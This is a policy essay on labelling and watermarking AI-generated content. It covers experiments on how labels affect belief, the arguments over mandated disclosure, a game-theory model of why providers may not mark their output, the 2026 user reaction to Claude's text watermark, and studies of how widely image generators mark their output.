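Nearly all the experiments on this question use a visible label or warning, not a hidden mark. They therefore show what happens if a platform or publisher reads the mark and displays the result. If nobody does that, the mark has no effect on what people believe.

The largest study of images found a modest benefit from labelling. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, with or without a label. Across all the labels tested, belief in the posts' claims fell by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by only 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment, which would move a typical viewer from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of belief. A label that called the image "manipulated"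 had nearly twice that effect.

The plain label did not significantly change whether people said they would share the post. A reader may doubt a picture and still pass it on because it is funny or supports their side. These results give little support for using origin labels to slow the spread of fakes.

Every image in that study was misleading, so a participant who became more sceptical of everything would have seemed to judge better. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 posts, in which true and false claims appeared equally often with human-made and AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, one saw accurate labels, and the last saw wrong labelling on a third of the posts.

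People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims that came with AI images when the images were labelled, and 82.1% when they were not. But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, people were slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones with labels than without, although the difference was barely statistically significant. They seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and the absence of a label as "true". About three quarters of those who had seen the labels still wanted them on real platforms.

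Warnings about deepfake video have larger effects. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a fake video in which a fictional official admits to taking a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5% of viewers judged the official guilty based on the video, compared with 47.1% of those who first read that it was a deepfake. For a second video, in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat, the figures were 87.5% and 56.0%.

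The warning had a much larger effect here than a small label on a social media post, but about half of the viewers still relied on a video they had been told was fake. That was true even of people who said they believed the warning. The groups had only 34 to 56 people each, and some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were meant to judge. A larger follow-up makes chance an unlikely explanation. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,250 people each, using a fake witness who accuses a politician of a hit-and-run. The warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt in both experiments, but the ratings remained higher than those from people who had never seen the video.

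### Why labels barely affect persuasion

Labels have much less effect when the content is an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written case for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost everyone who saw an "AI" label believed it, yet their support rose about as much as it did among people who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under two points. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

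Conversations with a chatbot give the same result. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with the EU's label for AI-generated content. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that this does not settle whether labels help in feeds, where people may not know whether AI made the content.

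*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot designed to flatter its users. Among 2,610 participants, a basic AI disclosure did not change any of the measured opinions of the chatbot. Explicit warnings about flattery lowered trust a little but had limited effect on whether people followed its advice.

A video of a confession persuades because it seems to record something that happened, so learning that a computer made it removes the reason to believe it. An argument for paying student athletes, however, gives reasons that readers can weigh no matter who wrote it. Knowing the origin of content is useful when the content serves as evidence of an event, so the case for labelling is stronger for realistic images, audio and video than for text. Text watermarks may still help a teacher check whether a student wrote an essay, but an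 origin label is unlikely to protect voters from a persuasive chatbot.

### Effects on honest and unlabelled content

A label may also reduce trust in accurate content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first study, an "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. A "false" label on false headlines lowered ratings by 9.33 points. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that labels lowered perceived accuracy, in a representative sample of British adults.

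The penalty arose because participants assumed that the AI had done everything. When Altay and Gilardi told them that a journalist had chosen the topic and an AI had written a first draft, or only polished the text, the label no longer had a significant effect. A label that states what the AI did could therefore avoid much of the penalty. A watermark can't supply this detail, but signed metadata could, if it stayed with the file. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar finding for news images. People responded better to a generated picture when the publisher said that it protected someone's privacy than when the publisher gave only a disclaimer, though they still trusted the publisher less than if it had used a photograph.

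This penalty also applies outside journalism. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, and another in which 565 people rated paintings lower when they were described as AI-generated than when the same paintings were described as human work. A duty that leads to more labels would extend this penalty to users who have deceived nobody. It is debatable whether that is unfair. If buyers care whether a person painted a picture, the lower rating reflects a real preference, and not disclosing the use of AI would deny them the chance to act on it.

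False marks are a more serious danger. Clark and Lewandowsky also showed some participants a real video of the official's confession and told them it was a deepfake. The share who judged the official guilty based on the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. In the influencer experiment, the equivalent share fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%. Anyone who could forge a mark on genuine footage might hope for an effect close to the one in the confession experiment.

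Labelling some content may also make people trust unlabelled content too much. Research on fact-checking has found an "implied truth effect": when some false stories carry a warning, people are more likely to believe those without one. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. The evidence for AI labels is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found such an effect for false claims with human-made images, while Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either of their studies. The results may differ because people are used to treating pictures as proof. The difference could also be due to chance, since the effects are small. Nobody has yet measured them over months of ordinary use.

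### The general case against compulsory disclosure

These modest results are consistent with criticism of disclosure laws in other fields. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that lawmakers use disclosure too often and expect too much from it. For it to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, firms have to supply it properly, and people have to notice, understand and use it well. Most people have little time for this, and every new notice competes for their attention with those they already ignore. Disclosure remains popular, they say, because it costs governments little money, offends few people, and lets governments put off more effective measures.

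Defenders reply that the record varies, for reasons lawmakers can learn from. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure systems and concluded that the successful ones give people simple information when they are deciding, in a form that fits their habits, and lead firms to change what they do. An energy class on the front of a fridge meets this test much better than a 30-page mortgage disclosure.

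A machine-readable mark avoids one of the critics' main objections because a platform's software can check every upload for it, so users don't have to read anything. But the benefit then depends on the platform looking for the mark and deciding what to do about it, and the AI Act does not require platforms to do either.

The worry that labels will displace better measures is harder to answer. Höltervennhoff and colleagues warn that labels are no excuse to neglect other safeguards, such as removing misinformation. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues instead for laws against specific harms, including sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented. A victim of such an image gains little from a mark confirming that it is fake. But a government can both require marks and punish the harm, and a mark may help investigators find the service that produced an image. The critics' objection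 holds only if a marking law leads legislators to believe they have dealt with the problem.

### Where the analogy breaks down

An "AI-generated" label describes how someone made a picture. It does not warn of a danger as "contains peanuts" does, because the picture may be an honest illustration. The closest equivalent among food labels is the EU's label for genetically modified food, which also describes a method of production. The EU requires this label even on products such as refined oil, where tests may be unable to detect the modified DNA. Inspectors can enforce the rule because each business in the supply chain must pass the information to the next in writing, but people share AI content through screenshots and group chats, where nobody keeps such records.

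The label on a jar also stays there until someone opens the jar, and anyone who can read can use it, whereas an AI mark needs a detector, and edits or uploads may destroy it. A shop that sells organic carrots has a reason to leave the organic label on, because it raises the price, but someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph has a reason to remove the mark.

Susser and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the original purpose of watermarks. A banknote's watermark shows that the note is genuine, so its designers worry about forgery, whereas an AI watermark shows that content is synthetic, so its designers worry mostly about removal. They also have to consider forgery, because a false mark could discredit a real photograph. Few product labels have to withstand both removal and forgery.

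### What a uniform duty would add

A detected mark is useful whether or not other companies mark their output. A uniform duty matters for unmarked content, because the absence of a mark is evidence that content was not AI-generated only if nearly every provider marks its output and nearly every mark survives.

Suppose that 1,000 of every 10,000 pictures on a platform are AI-generated and, for simplicity, that detectors recognise every company's marks and all marks survive. If voluntary marking covers half of the AI pictures, 500 of the 9,500 unmarked pictures are AI-generated, or about 5%. If a law raises coverage to 90%, only 100 of the 9,100 unmarked pictures are AI-generated, or about 1%. A viewer who assumes that unmarked pictures are real would then be wrong much less often.

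The remaining errors would be worse, though. If 50 of the 1,000 AI pictures come from people who intend to deceive and deliberately choose a tool that leaves no mark, the law won't affect those pictures. They would rise from a tenth of the unmarked AI pictures to half, and would circulate among content that viewers have better reason to trust. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that propagandists will use unmarked models so that their fakes seem real, and will put false marks on real images so that those seem fake. It still supports watermarking, because watermarking creates friction for ordinary users and will probably reduce the volume of manipulative content.

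Opponents of a mandate would instead let people vouch for genuine content. *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, recommends voluntary C2PA records for all online content, human-made or not. The economics of unraveling gives this proposal some support, because a news agency with a real photograph wants people to know it is real, and its customers will pay for proof. YouTube already shows a "captured with a camera" notice when a video's signed metadata confirms it. But a missing record would be a reason for suspicion only once most genuine pictures carried one. Susser and colleagues note that this requires the tools to cover all content, in a fairly stable system where platforms preserve the metadata and people do not try to cheat. Until then, viewers could not use a missing record to tell a real photograph taken on an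 old phone from an unmarked fake.

Susser and colleagues propose using watermarks to measure AI content in aggregate, much as health officials test sewage to track a disease across a city without testing every resident. A music service or a publisher of scientific papers, for example, could estimate how much of its new material comes from AI. The estimate would still be useful with some lost marks and a few false alarms, provided that their rates are known and fairly stable. It would be badly wrong if a major provider stopped marking its output and nobody could tell how much was missing. A uniform duty to watermark is therefore worth more to someone measuring AI content across a whole platform than to a viewer deciding whether one unmarked picture is real.

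## Whether providers would mark their output without a law

Google began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024, two years before any EU law required it. OpenAI had a working text watermark that year but decided not to use it. A mandate would add little except paperwork if most companies would eventually follow Google. If most would follow OpenAI instead, voluntary marking will leave output unmarked wherever customers dislike the watermark.

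### What a provider gains by marking

Marking output voluntarily might improve a provider's reputation. Customers sometimes reward an AI company for its conduct. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic gained users from a wave of consumer support after a feud with the US government. But people could follow that feud in the news and take sides, whereas they cannot see a hidden watermark. A watermark can also embarrass the company that uses it. Fact-checkers could trace the fake picture of Maduro to Google because Google had marked it. A company that left no mark could have avoided being identified.

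Business customers may have more practical reasons to want marks. Susser and colleagues expect companies that buy AI services to welcome marks as a way to see how much their staff use a service and whether it is worth the price. Providers may not want to supply evidence that a service is underperforming, but Susser and colleagues think they will probably add marks if paying customers ask for them. Some might even advertise the feature, much as Google and Meta built tracking tools to show advertisers that their adverts worked.

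There are signs of this demand, though it seems limited so far. Anthropic offers its detector to selected enterprises that must check their own Claude output for marks. Some presumably need to do so because of the new transparency rules, so demand would be weaker without a law. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, told its business readers that the watermark itself "may not matter much to most companies".

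AI developers also have an interest in recognising AI output when they collect training data from the web. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output gradually lose the rarer features of the original human data, a process known as model collapse. Other researchers have since found that developers can largely avoid model collapse by keeping the human data in the training set, but developers would still rather know what they are training on.

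Being able to filter AI text out of web data gives a provider only a limited reason to mark its output. Suppose that four providers each produce a quarter of the AI text on the web. A provider that marks alone can filter out its own quarter, but it could also do that by keeping a log of its output. To remove the rest, it needs its competitors to mark their text and share their detectors, and they gain nothing from helping it. All four would benefit if they all marked, but most of the benefit from each provider's mark goes to its rivals.

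Companies that own both an image generator and a social network, such as Meta and TikTok, keep more of the benefit of marking. They want to know how people use their tools, and many of their users want to know whether what they see is AI-made. They also face legal pressure, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce certain risks to society and lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the possible measures. But labelling content based on its marks can annoy users. Meta changed its labelling policy in 2024 after users complained that it had labelled real photographs as AI-made because someone had retouched them with an AI tool.

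### Voluntary records for all content

ITIF favors voluntary C2PA records on all content, including work made by people. It argues that if someone strips the label from a harmful fake, viewers who have learned to rely on labels may believe it, while losing the record of a real photograph does little harm. ITIF therefore wants labels on content that someone is willing to vouch for. It suggests that government agencies start by labeling their own publications and that public campaigns teach people how to read the records.

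ITIF would deal with harmful content through laws that apply whatever tool someone used to make it. For example, a law requiring election campaigns to disclose any materially deceptive media would cover a recording of a human impersonator faking a politician's phone call, which a marking rule for AI systems would not cover.

The proposal would work even if no AI provider wanted to mark anything, because publishers such as the BBC and camera makers such as Canon would do the marking. But it would do little to help a teacher with a suspicious essay, a music service sorting its uploads or a developer cleaning its training data. They are looking for AI content that nobody has declared, so they need the provider's cooperation.

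### What a provider may lose

Fábrega and colleagues doubt that disclosure fits providers' business interests, because it may discourage people from using their tools. They expect providers to put other financial priorities first if there is no outside pressure.

Some users want unmarked output so they can pass it off as their own. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that some Claude users admitted they didn't want clients or teachers to detect their use of AI. Others have more innocent reasons. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* points out that a press officer who writes a release and has Claude translate it could end up with a document that carries an AI signature.

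*Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Gruber, 2026) also objects on principle, arguing that no writing tool should give up even "an iota of clarity" to hide clues about where the text came from. The tests described earlier found little or no loss of quality, but they used open-weight models or Google's own data. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Anthropic could settle the question of quality for Claude, at little expense, by publishing answers generated with and without the watermark. No provider has done this, so customers who worry about quality have no way to check, and a company can lose business over a defect that may not exist.

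### A game with two providers

A simple game shows how these incentives combine. Two similar firms sell AI writing tools, and each decides whether to mark its output. The numbers are invented profits, with the firm's own first and its rival's second.

| | Rival marks | Rival does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm marks** | 9.5, 9.5 | 7.5, 12 |
| **Firm does not mark** | 12, 7.5 | 10, 10 |

If two providers both mark their output, each earns slightly less than if neither does, because marking costs money and some customers use AI less when its output is marked. If only one provider marks, some of its customers move to the other.

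If its rival marks, a firm earns 9.5 by marking and 12 by not marking. If its rival doesn't mark, the firm earns 7.5 by marking and 10 by not marking. Either way, it earns 2.5 more by not marking. The same is true of its rival, so neither marks and each earns 10.

The firms prefer this result because each would earn less if both marked their output. A law that forced them to mark would cost them 1 unit in total. Only benefits to outsiders, such as people who see a fake picture or a teacher who reads an essay, could justify the law. Those benefits would have to exceed the firms' loss, the cost of enforcement and any harm to honest users.

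Now suppose that people trust AI tools more when both firms mark their output. Schools that had banned chatbots might allow them, for example, once teachers can check for a mark. Each firm then earns 11 when both mark, and the other numbers stay the same. A firm still earns more by leaving its output unmarked, whether its rival marks (12 rather than 11) or doesn't (10 rather than 7.5). So both again leave their output unmarked, and each earns 10 instead of 11. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had marked. A mandate would help the firms here as well as outsiders, and the firms might ask for one.

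Firms that compete for years may keep marking their output without a law. A firm that stops marking earns 12 units instead of 11 in the first year. If its rival then stops too, the firm earns 1 unit less in every later year than if both had kept marking. Continuing to mark is worthwhile if the firm values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. Voluntary pledges, such as the one AI companies made at the White House in 2023, could work this way.

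Firms can sustain an agreement to mark their output only if each can tell whether the other is keeping it, and hidden watermarks make this difficult. A firm cannot find its rival's mark without the rival's key or detector. Nemecek and colleagues note that a provider could switch its watermark off for predictable text such as code, and no outsider could tell. The agreement also becomes harder to sustain as more firms enter the market, because any of them can attract customers by offering unmarked output. If marking doesn't raise profits, the firms have no reason to cooperate.

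A penalty changes the choice more directly. A firm weighs the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that exceeds 2.5, marking is each firm's best choice, whatever its rival does and whether or not marking builds trust. A fine of 30 units with a 10% chance of having to pay would be enough, because the expected penalty is 3.

A smaller penalty may not get firms to mark their output. With an expected penalty of 2 and no gain from trust, a firm still does better by not marking. Both firms then leave their output unmarked and expect to earn 8 each, less than if both had marked. If marking builds trust, the same penalty makes each firm willing to mark as long as it expects the other to do so. A believable public commitment by one firm could then lead the other to mark too.

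Private benefits from marking can motivate a firm in the same way as a penalty for not marking. If business customers paid a firm an extra 3 units for marked output, it would mark without any law. The dispute over mandates is therefore partly about how much a company loses by marking when its competitors don't, and how much of the benefit it can keep.

### OpenAI's unused watermark

In August 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year. In OpenAI's 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not. In another survey that OpenAI commissioned, people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. These results resemble the conflict in the game, where the public wants marks but a firm that adds them alone risks losing customers.

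The survey doesn't show that OpenAI would have lost a quarter of its profit, as the only provider that marks its output does in the game. If profit depended directly on use, nearly all the users who said they would use ChatGPT less would have had to stop using it to cause a loss that large. Many might have cut back only a little, and people often don't do what they tell a survey they will. OpenAI's public concerns, such as false positives, were also reasonable. Fábrega and colleagues list a possible fall in use as one of several reported reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much it affected the decision.

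OpenAI has been more willing to mark images and audio than text. Axios reported in August 2026 that its watermarking focused mainly on those two media. This may be because marks in images and audio are more reliable, or because fewer customers need to present a generated picture as their own work than a generated essay. In either case, the disadvantage of marking output when competitors do not seems to differ by medium, and voluntary marking is likely to be weakest for text.

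Google's decision to watermark Gemini's text is harder to reconcile with the game, because its largest competitor did not do the same. Google may have lost few customers because few knew about the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues observe that Google's move attracted far less public attention than Anthropic's did two years later. Google also runs a search engine and YouTube, so it has more use for a way to recognise AI content than a company that only sells a chatbot.

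### The reaction to Claude's watermark

Customers noticed in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all their text, with no way to turn the mark off. Anthropic said it was adding the watermark to comply with the AI Act, and would apply it worldwide because it did not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. It also stressed that other major developers had signed the same EU Code and would add their own watermarks. A company worried about being the only one to mark its text would have good reason to tell its customers this.

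凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, says that within days of Anthropic's announcement, dozens of people had posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions over the watermark. Business Insider interviewed four of them. One, Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, had cancelled a plan that costs at least $100 a month and was moving to Cursor and Grok. He feared that using Claude only to translate or spell-check his own writing would leave a mark on it, which could cause trouble in workplaces with strict rules on AI. TechRadar's *'New models will mark AI-generated content from day one'* originally had a headline quoting a prediction that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers".

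Other users looked for a way to keep using Claude without the watermark. Within a week, a tool advertised as removing it had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that the tool worked. Stars are bookmarks, so they indicate interest in the tool but not how many people used it or stopped paying for Claude.

Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not risen since the announcement. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and a few days was too short a time to be sure. Gizmodo noted that people often announce on X that they are leaving AI companies, and that some people cancelling Claude at the time cited an unrelated news story about the wife of Anthropic's chief executive.

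Some later reports appeared to show real damage, but the watermark can't have caused the slowdown described in one of them. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported in *退訂潮？Claude Code增速自逾600%驟降至5.2% 後續留存率才是關鍵* (2026) that growth at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had dropped from over 600% to 5.2%, and mentioned the watermark alongside new usage limits and competition from OpenAI's Codex. Its figures ended on 10 August, about when the announcement came out.

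Revenue figures cover a longer period. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion from July to September, 45% more than in the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). However, a quarterly total doesn't show changes within the quarter. In *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) estimated that revenue barely grew between July and September, after rising by 141% in the second quarter, and attributed the slowdown to "several possible reasons". Its timing is as consistent with the usage limits and competition from Codex as with a reaction to the watermark.

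Estimates of web traffic show no mass departure of users. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the share of new claude.ai users still active after six months had risen from 25% to 45%. Most of that period fell before August, so the increase is weak evidence about the watermark's effect. *Anthropic Claude Corporate Logins Up Another 14% in October* (Voronoi, 2026) is more useful because it covers the months afterwards. It estimates that corporate logins rose by 14.1% in October and set a record in mid-November, while developer console visits rose by 37% in October. Freelancers and students, who may have the most to fear from a detector, are probably not well represented in either figure.

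Nobody has shown that Anthropic lost a measurable number of customers because of the watermark. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark*, written for companies that sell subscriptions, reached the same view early on. The later figures make a mass departure unlikely, though a loss of one or two per cent could easily go unnoticed in them.

The episode was also a milder test than the one the game describes. At first the watermark applied only to models launched from 2 August, so customers could avoid it for a while by staying with an older model. Customers who considered leaving also knew that the same law bound Anthropic's main competitors. A company that marked its text by choice, with no prospect that others would follow, might lose more customers.

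If few customers leave, a firm loses less by marking alone. Suppose it earns 9.4 instead of 7.5, and its rival earns 10.1 instead of 12. Without a law, each firm still does better by not marking, but only by 0.6. A modest fine or a few business customers who wanted the mark would be enough to make marking worthwhile. In that case, a mandate for text would cost companies little, and the angry posts of August 2026 are a poor guide to that cost.

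### Measuring AI content without accusing anyone

Much of the resistance to watermarking comes from people who fear that a detector will expose them. Susser and colleagues think that their proposal to measure AI content in aggregate could reduce this resistance. They call this the "ecosystem" use of watermarks, and they call checking whether AI made a single item the "forensic" use. In the ecosystem use, many providers contribute marks to a common measurement, and no single result counts as evidence against anyone.

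The preprint server arXiv has taken both approaches without watermarks. It began to treat made-up references as evidence of careless AI use and ban the authors responsible, which caused controversy. It had also noticed a flood of AI-written survey articles in computer science and stopped accepting survey articles in that field before peer review. To make that decision, arXiv had to estimate the overall problem but didn't have to judge any particular author.

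A weak watermark can be good enough for such an estimate. Suppose that a university checks 10,000 essays of about 200 tokens, and that 1,000 of them carry a mark. The detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested finds 39% of marked passages at that length and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it would flag 390 marked essays and 90 unmarked ones. As a way to catch cheats this is poor, since nearly a fifth of the flagged students would be innocent and 610 marked essays would escape notice. But the university knows that 4.8% of its essays triggered a flag, and it can work backwards:

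share marked = (0.048 − 0.01) / (0.39 − 0.01) = 0.10

The estimate is 10%, which is correct, and chance would rarely move it by more than about one percentage point. The university could then decide to set more oral exams without accusing anybody. But it would need to know the detector's error rates for the kind of essays its students write. Nemecek and colleagues report that no provider has published such figures for a system in use.

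This approach changes incentives most inside companies. Employees may resist watermarks that let a manager see which of them relied on AI, but they have less reason to object to a figure for the whole company. Similarly, people who post AI pictures on a platform gain little by removing a mark if the platform publishes only the overall share of AI content. In the game, fewer customers would leave a provider that was the only one to mark its output, so its loss would be smaller.

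It also makes complete coverage less important. The market for AI models is concentrated, so Susser and colleagues think persuading a few major providers to mark their output would cover a large share of AI content. The small amount from models that people run themselves would hardly affect the total, although it matters a great deal to someone checking one suspicious video.

Both uses rely on the same mark, so a customer who worries about exposure has to trust that nobody will run the detector on a single essay, but Anthropic has promised a detector that outsiders can use. A provider could reassure customers more by giving access only to approved bodies that publish totals, but then teachers and fact-checkers would lose the tool that many supporters of marking want them to have.

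Some providers may also mark their output for a less welcome reason, surveillance. Images and video have room for a watermark that identifies the account behind them, and Susser and colleagues suggest that its usefulness for surveillance could end up driving adoption. Text has much less room, but a provider could give each customer a different key and trace a passage to its source by checking which key matches the watermark. Anthropic says its watermark carries no identifying information. Nemecek and colleagues point out that only an independent audit of the keys could confirm this, and no auditor has access to them.

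Even the ecosystem approach gives a provider little reason to mark output when people use its tool to write homework, songs or social media posts that appear elsewhere. Susser and colleagues expect that providers in these markets will not want to produce evidence that their tools were used, whether for one item or for millions. They think companies would resist a duty to disclose totals less than a duty to label each item, so pressure from record companies or regulators might succeed even though customer demand does not.

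## What providers did before and after the EU duty applied

Before August 2026, most large providers marked their images, few marked their text, and most small image generators marked nothing. Since then, Anthropic has started watermarking Claude's text worldwide, and OpenAI has started watermarking ChatGPT's text in the EU. It is much less clear whether the law has changed what small providers do.

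### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House pledge in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, including Adobe and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The companies agreed to develop watermarks or other provenance systems for audio and images, and tools to check whether their own systems had made a particular item. The pledge set no deadline and did not cover text, so OpenAI did not break it by holding back its text watermark.

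At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They said they would work toward attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI-generated images, audio and video where appropriate. The wording left out text and was loose enough that a company could do very little without clearly breaking its promise.

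The companies kept these promises only in part. *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared seven AI companies in July 2025. Google put SynthID watermarks in its images but limited access to its online detector. Meta also used invisible marks, which only Meta and its partner platforms could detect. OpenAI relied on C2PA metadata, which it says it began adding to images with DALL·E 3. These three companies had largely done what they promised on marking. The institute found no image marking at three of the others, and the seventh, Anthropic, had no image generator.

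### Fifty image generators in 2025

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators, including some from lesser-known companies. They chose most from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store. The other ten came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that visitors can try in a browser.

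The researchers made at least two images with each system. One prompt asked for a PhD student, and the other asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused to depict Trump, they asked for a fake photograph of a flood in Maastricht instead. They then looked for marks in several ways:

- They read each system's documentation and any public code for mentions of marking.
- They searched the image files for metadata that mentioned AI.
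- They ran the images through C2PA's public checker.
- They used the two watermark detectors they could obtain. One was Google's, and the other was an open-source tool that reads marks from the software of Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models.

They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. The results depended heavily on where a system got its model.

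| Type of system | Tested | Marked | Marked only some images | No mark found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company runs its own model, such as ChatGPT or Midjourney | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| App uses another developer's model and says so, such as Bing Image Creator | 15 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Open model or demo on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| App under its own brand that doesn't name its model | 15 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
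| **All** | **50** | **14** | **5** | **31** |

Rijsbosch and colleagues are generous in describing the marking in these 19 systems as adequate. Five marked only some of their images. Eleven used metadata without an invisible watermark, so a screenshot would usually have carried no mark. Only three systems seem to have used an invisible watermark consistently: Gemini, Stability AI's DreamStudio and an app called ChatBox.

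The study may also have missed some marks. The researchers would have had no detector for a watermark that a company kept secret. Some apps had no download button, so the researchers had to save the images in other ways, which may have removed metadata. The 38% figure gives ChatGPT and an obscure phone app equal weight. The share of all AI images that carried a mark was probably higher, because the most popular services were among those that marked their images. But anyone who wanted an unmarked image could choose from many free tools.

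### Why marks were missing from smaller apps

Most of the smaller systems used models from a handful of developers, mainly Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Both developers had watermarking software, but images from apps built on their models often lacked a watermark. DreamStudio's images had one, for example, while three versions of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face produced images without one. The researchers found no watermark in images from Black Forest Labs' own demo on Hugging Face.

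The researchers found watermarks in six systems whose providers had not disclosed them. All six matched the open-source software that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use. Some of these providers may not have known their images were marked, since the watermark could have come with the model. This suggests that a few model developers could spread marking widely by building watermarks into their models, so that an app's images would be marked unless its developer removed the watermark.

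The Act makes this harder because Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as apps and websites, and not to the models inside them. Rijsbosch and colleagues worry that the work will therefore fall on small app developers, who have less money and expertise than the companies that build the models.

### What the pledges may have achieved

Five of the 50 systems came from companies that had made the White House pledge: ChatGPT, Gemini, Bing Image Creator, Adobe's Firefly and DreamStudio. All five marked their images, compared with 14 of the other 45.

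The apparent success of voluntary commitments may partly reflect company size, since the companies that made the pledge were also larger than most of the others. A fairer comparison is among the ten companies that ran their own models. All four that had made the pledge marked their images, and so did four of the six that hadn't (Ideogram, Midjourney, Runway and xAI). With so few companies, the difference could easily be chance. Large companies may also have marked images for their own reasons, such as keeping AI images out of their training data, and then found the pledge easy to make.

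### Visible labels

Only four of the 50 systems, or 8%, automatically put a visible label on the deepfake image. Five others had a label that users could avoid by changing a setting or paying for a subscription. The apps that charged to remove the label used it partly as a sales tool. Rijsbosch and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy the Act.

None of the nine systems labelled only deepfakes. To do that, an app would have to recognise requests for deepfakes, which may be difficult for a small company. Labelling every image is simpler, but it spoils pictures for users who don't intend to deceive anybody. Some large providers avoided the problem by refusing to make a picture of Trump.

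Rijsbosch and colleagues treated the company that runs an image app as a deployer, so they looked for a label within the image. An advertising agency that publishes a deepfake is also a deployer, and it could add its own label to a picture that the generator left unlabeled. The 8% therefore does not measure how many published deepfakes carry a label.

### Whether platforms showed the marks

Several social media companies also promised to label AI content, but they often failed to do so even when a file carried a mark. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that major platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts in a test. The same month, *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms. The file had a C2PA record, but only YouTube told viewers that the video was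 not real, and it put the notice in the description.

The *Post* used only one video, so Indicator's larger test is better evidence that platforms often failed to label AI content. A marking law that binds only providers won't necessarily fix this. In a Politico article that Uuk summarised in August 2026, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge said that providers would need to work with platforms to make the marks visible to users.

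### Who signed the EU Code

About 190 organisations had signed the EU Code by the end of July 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reported that 82 had signed the section for providers, 152 had signed the section for deployers, and some had signed both. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 of them in the providers' section.

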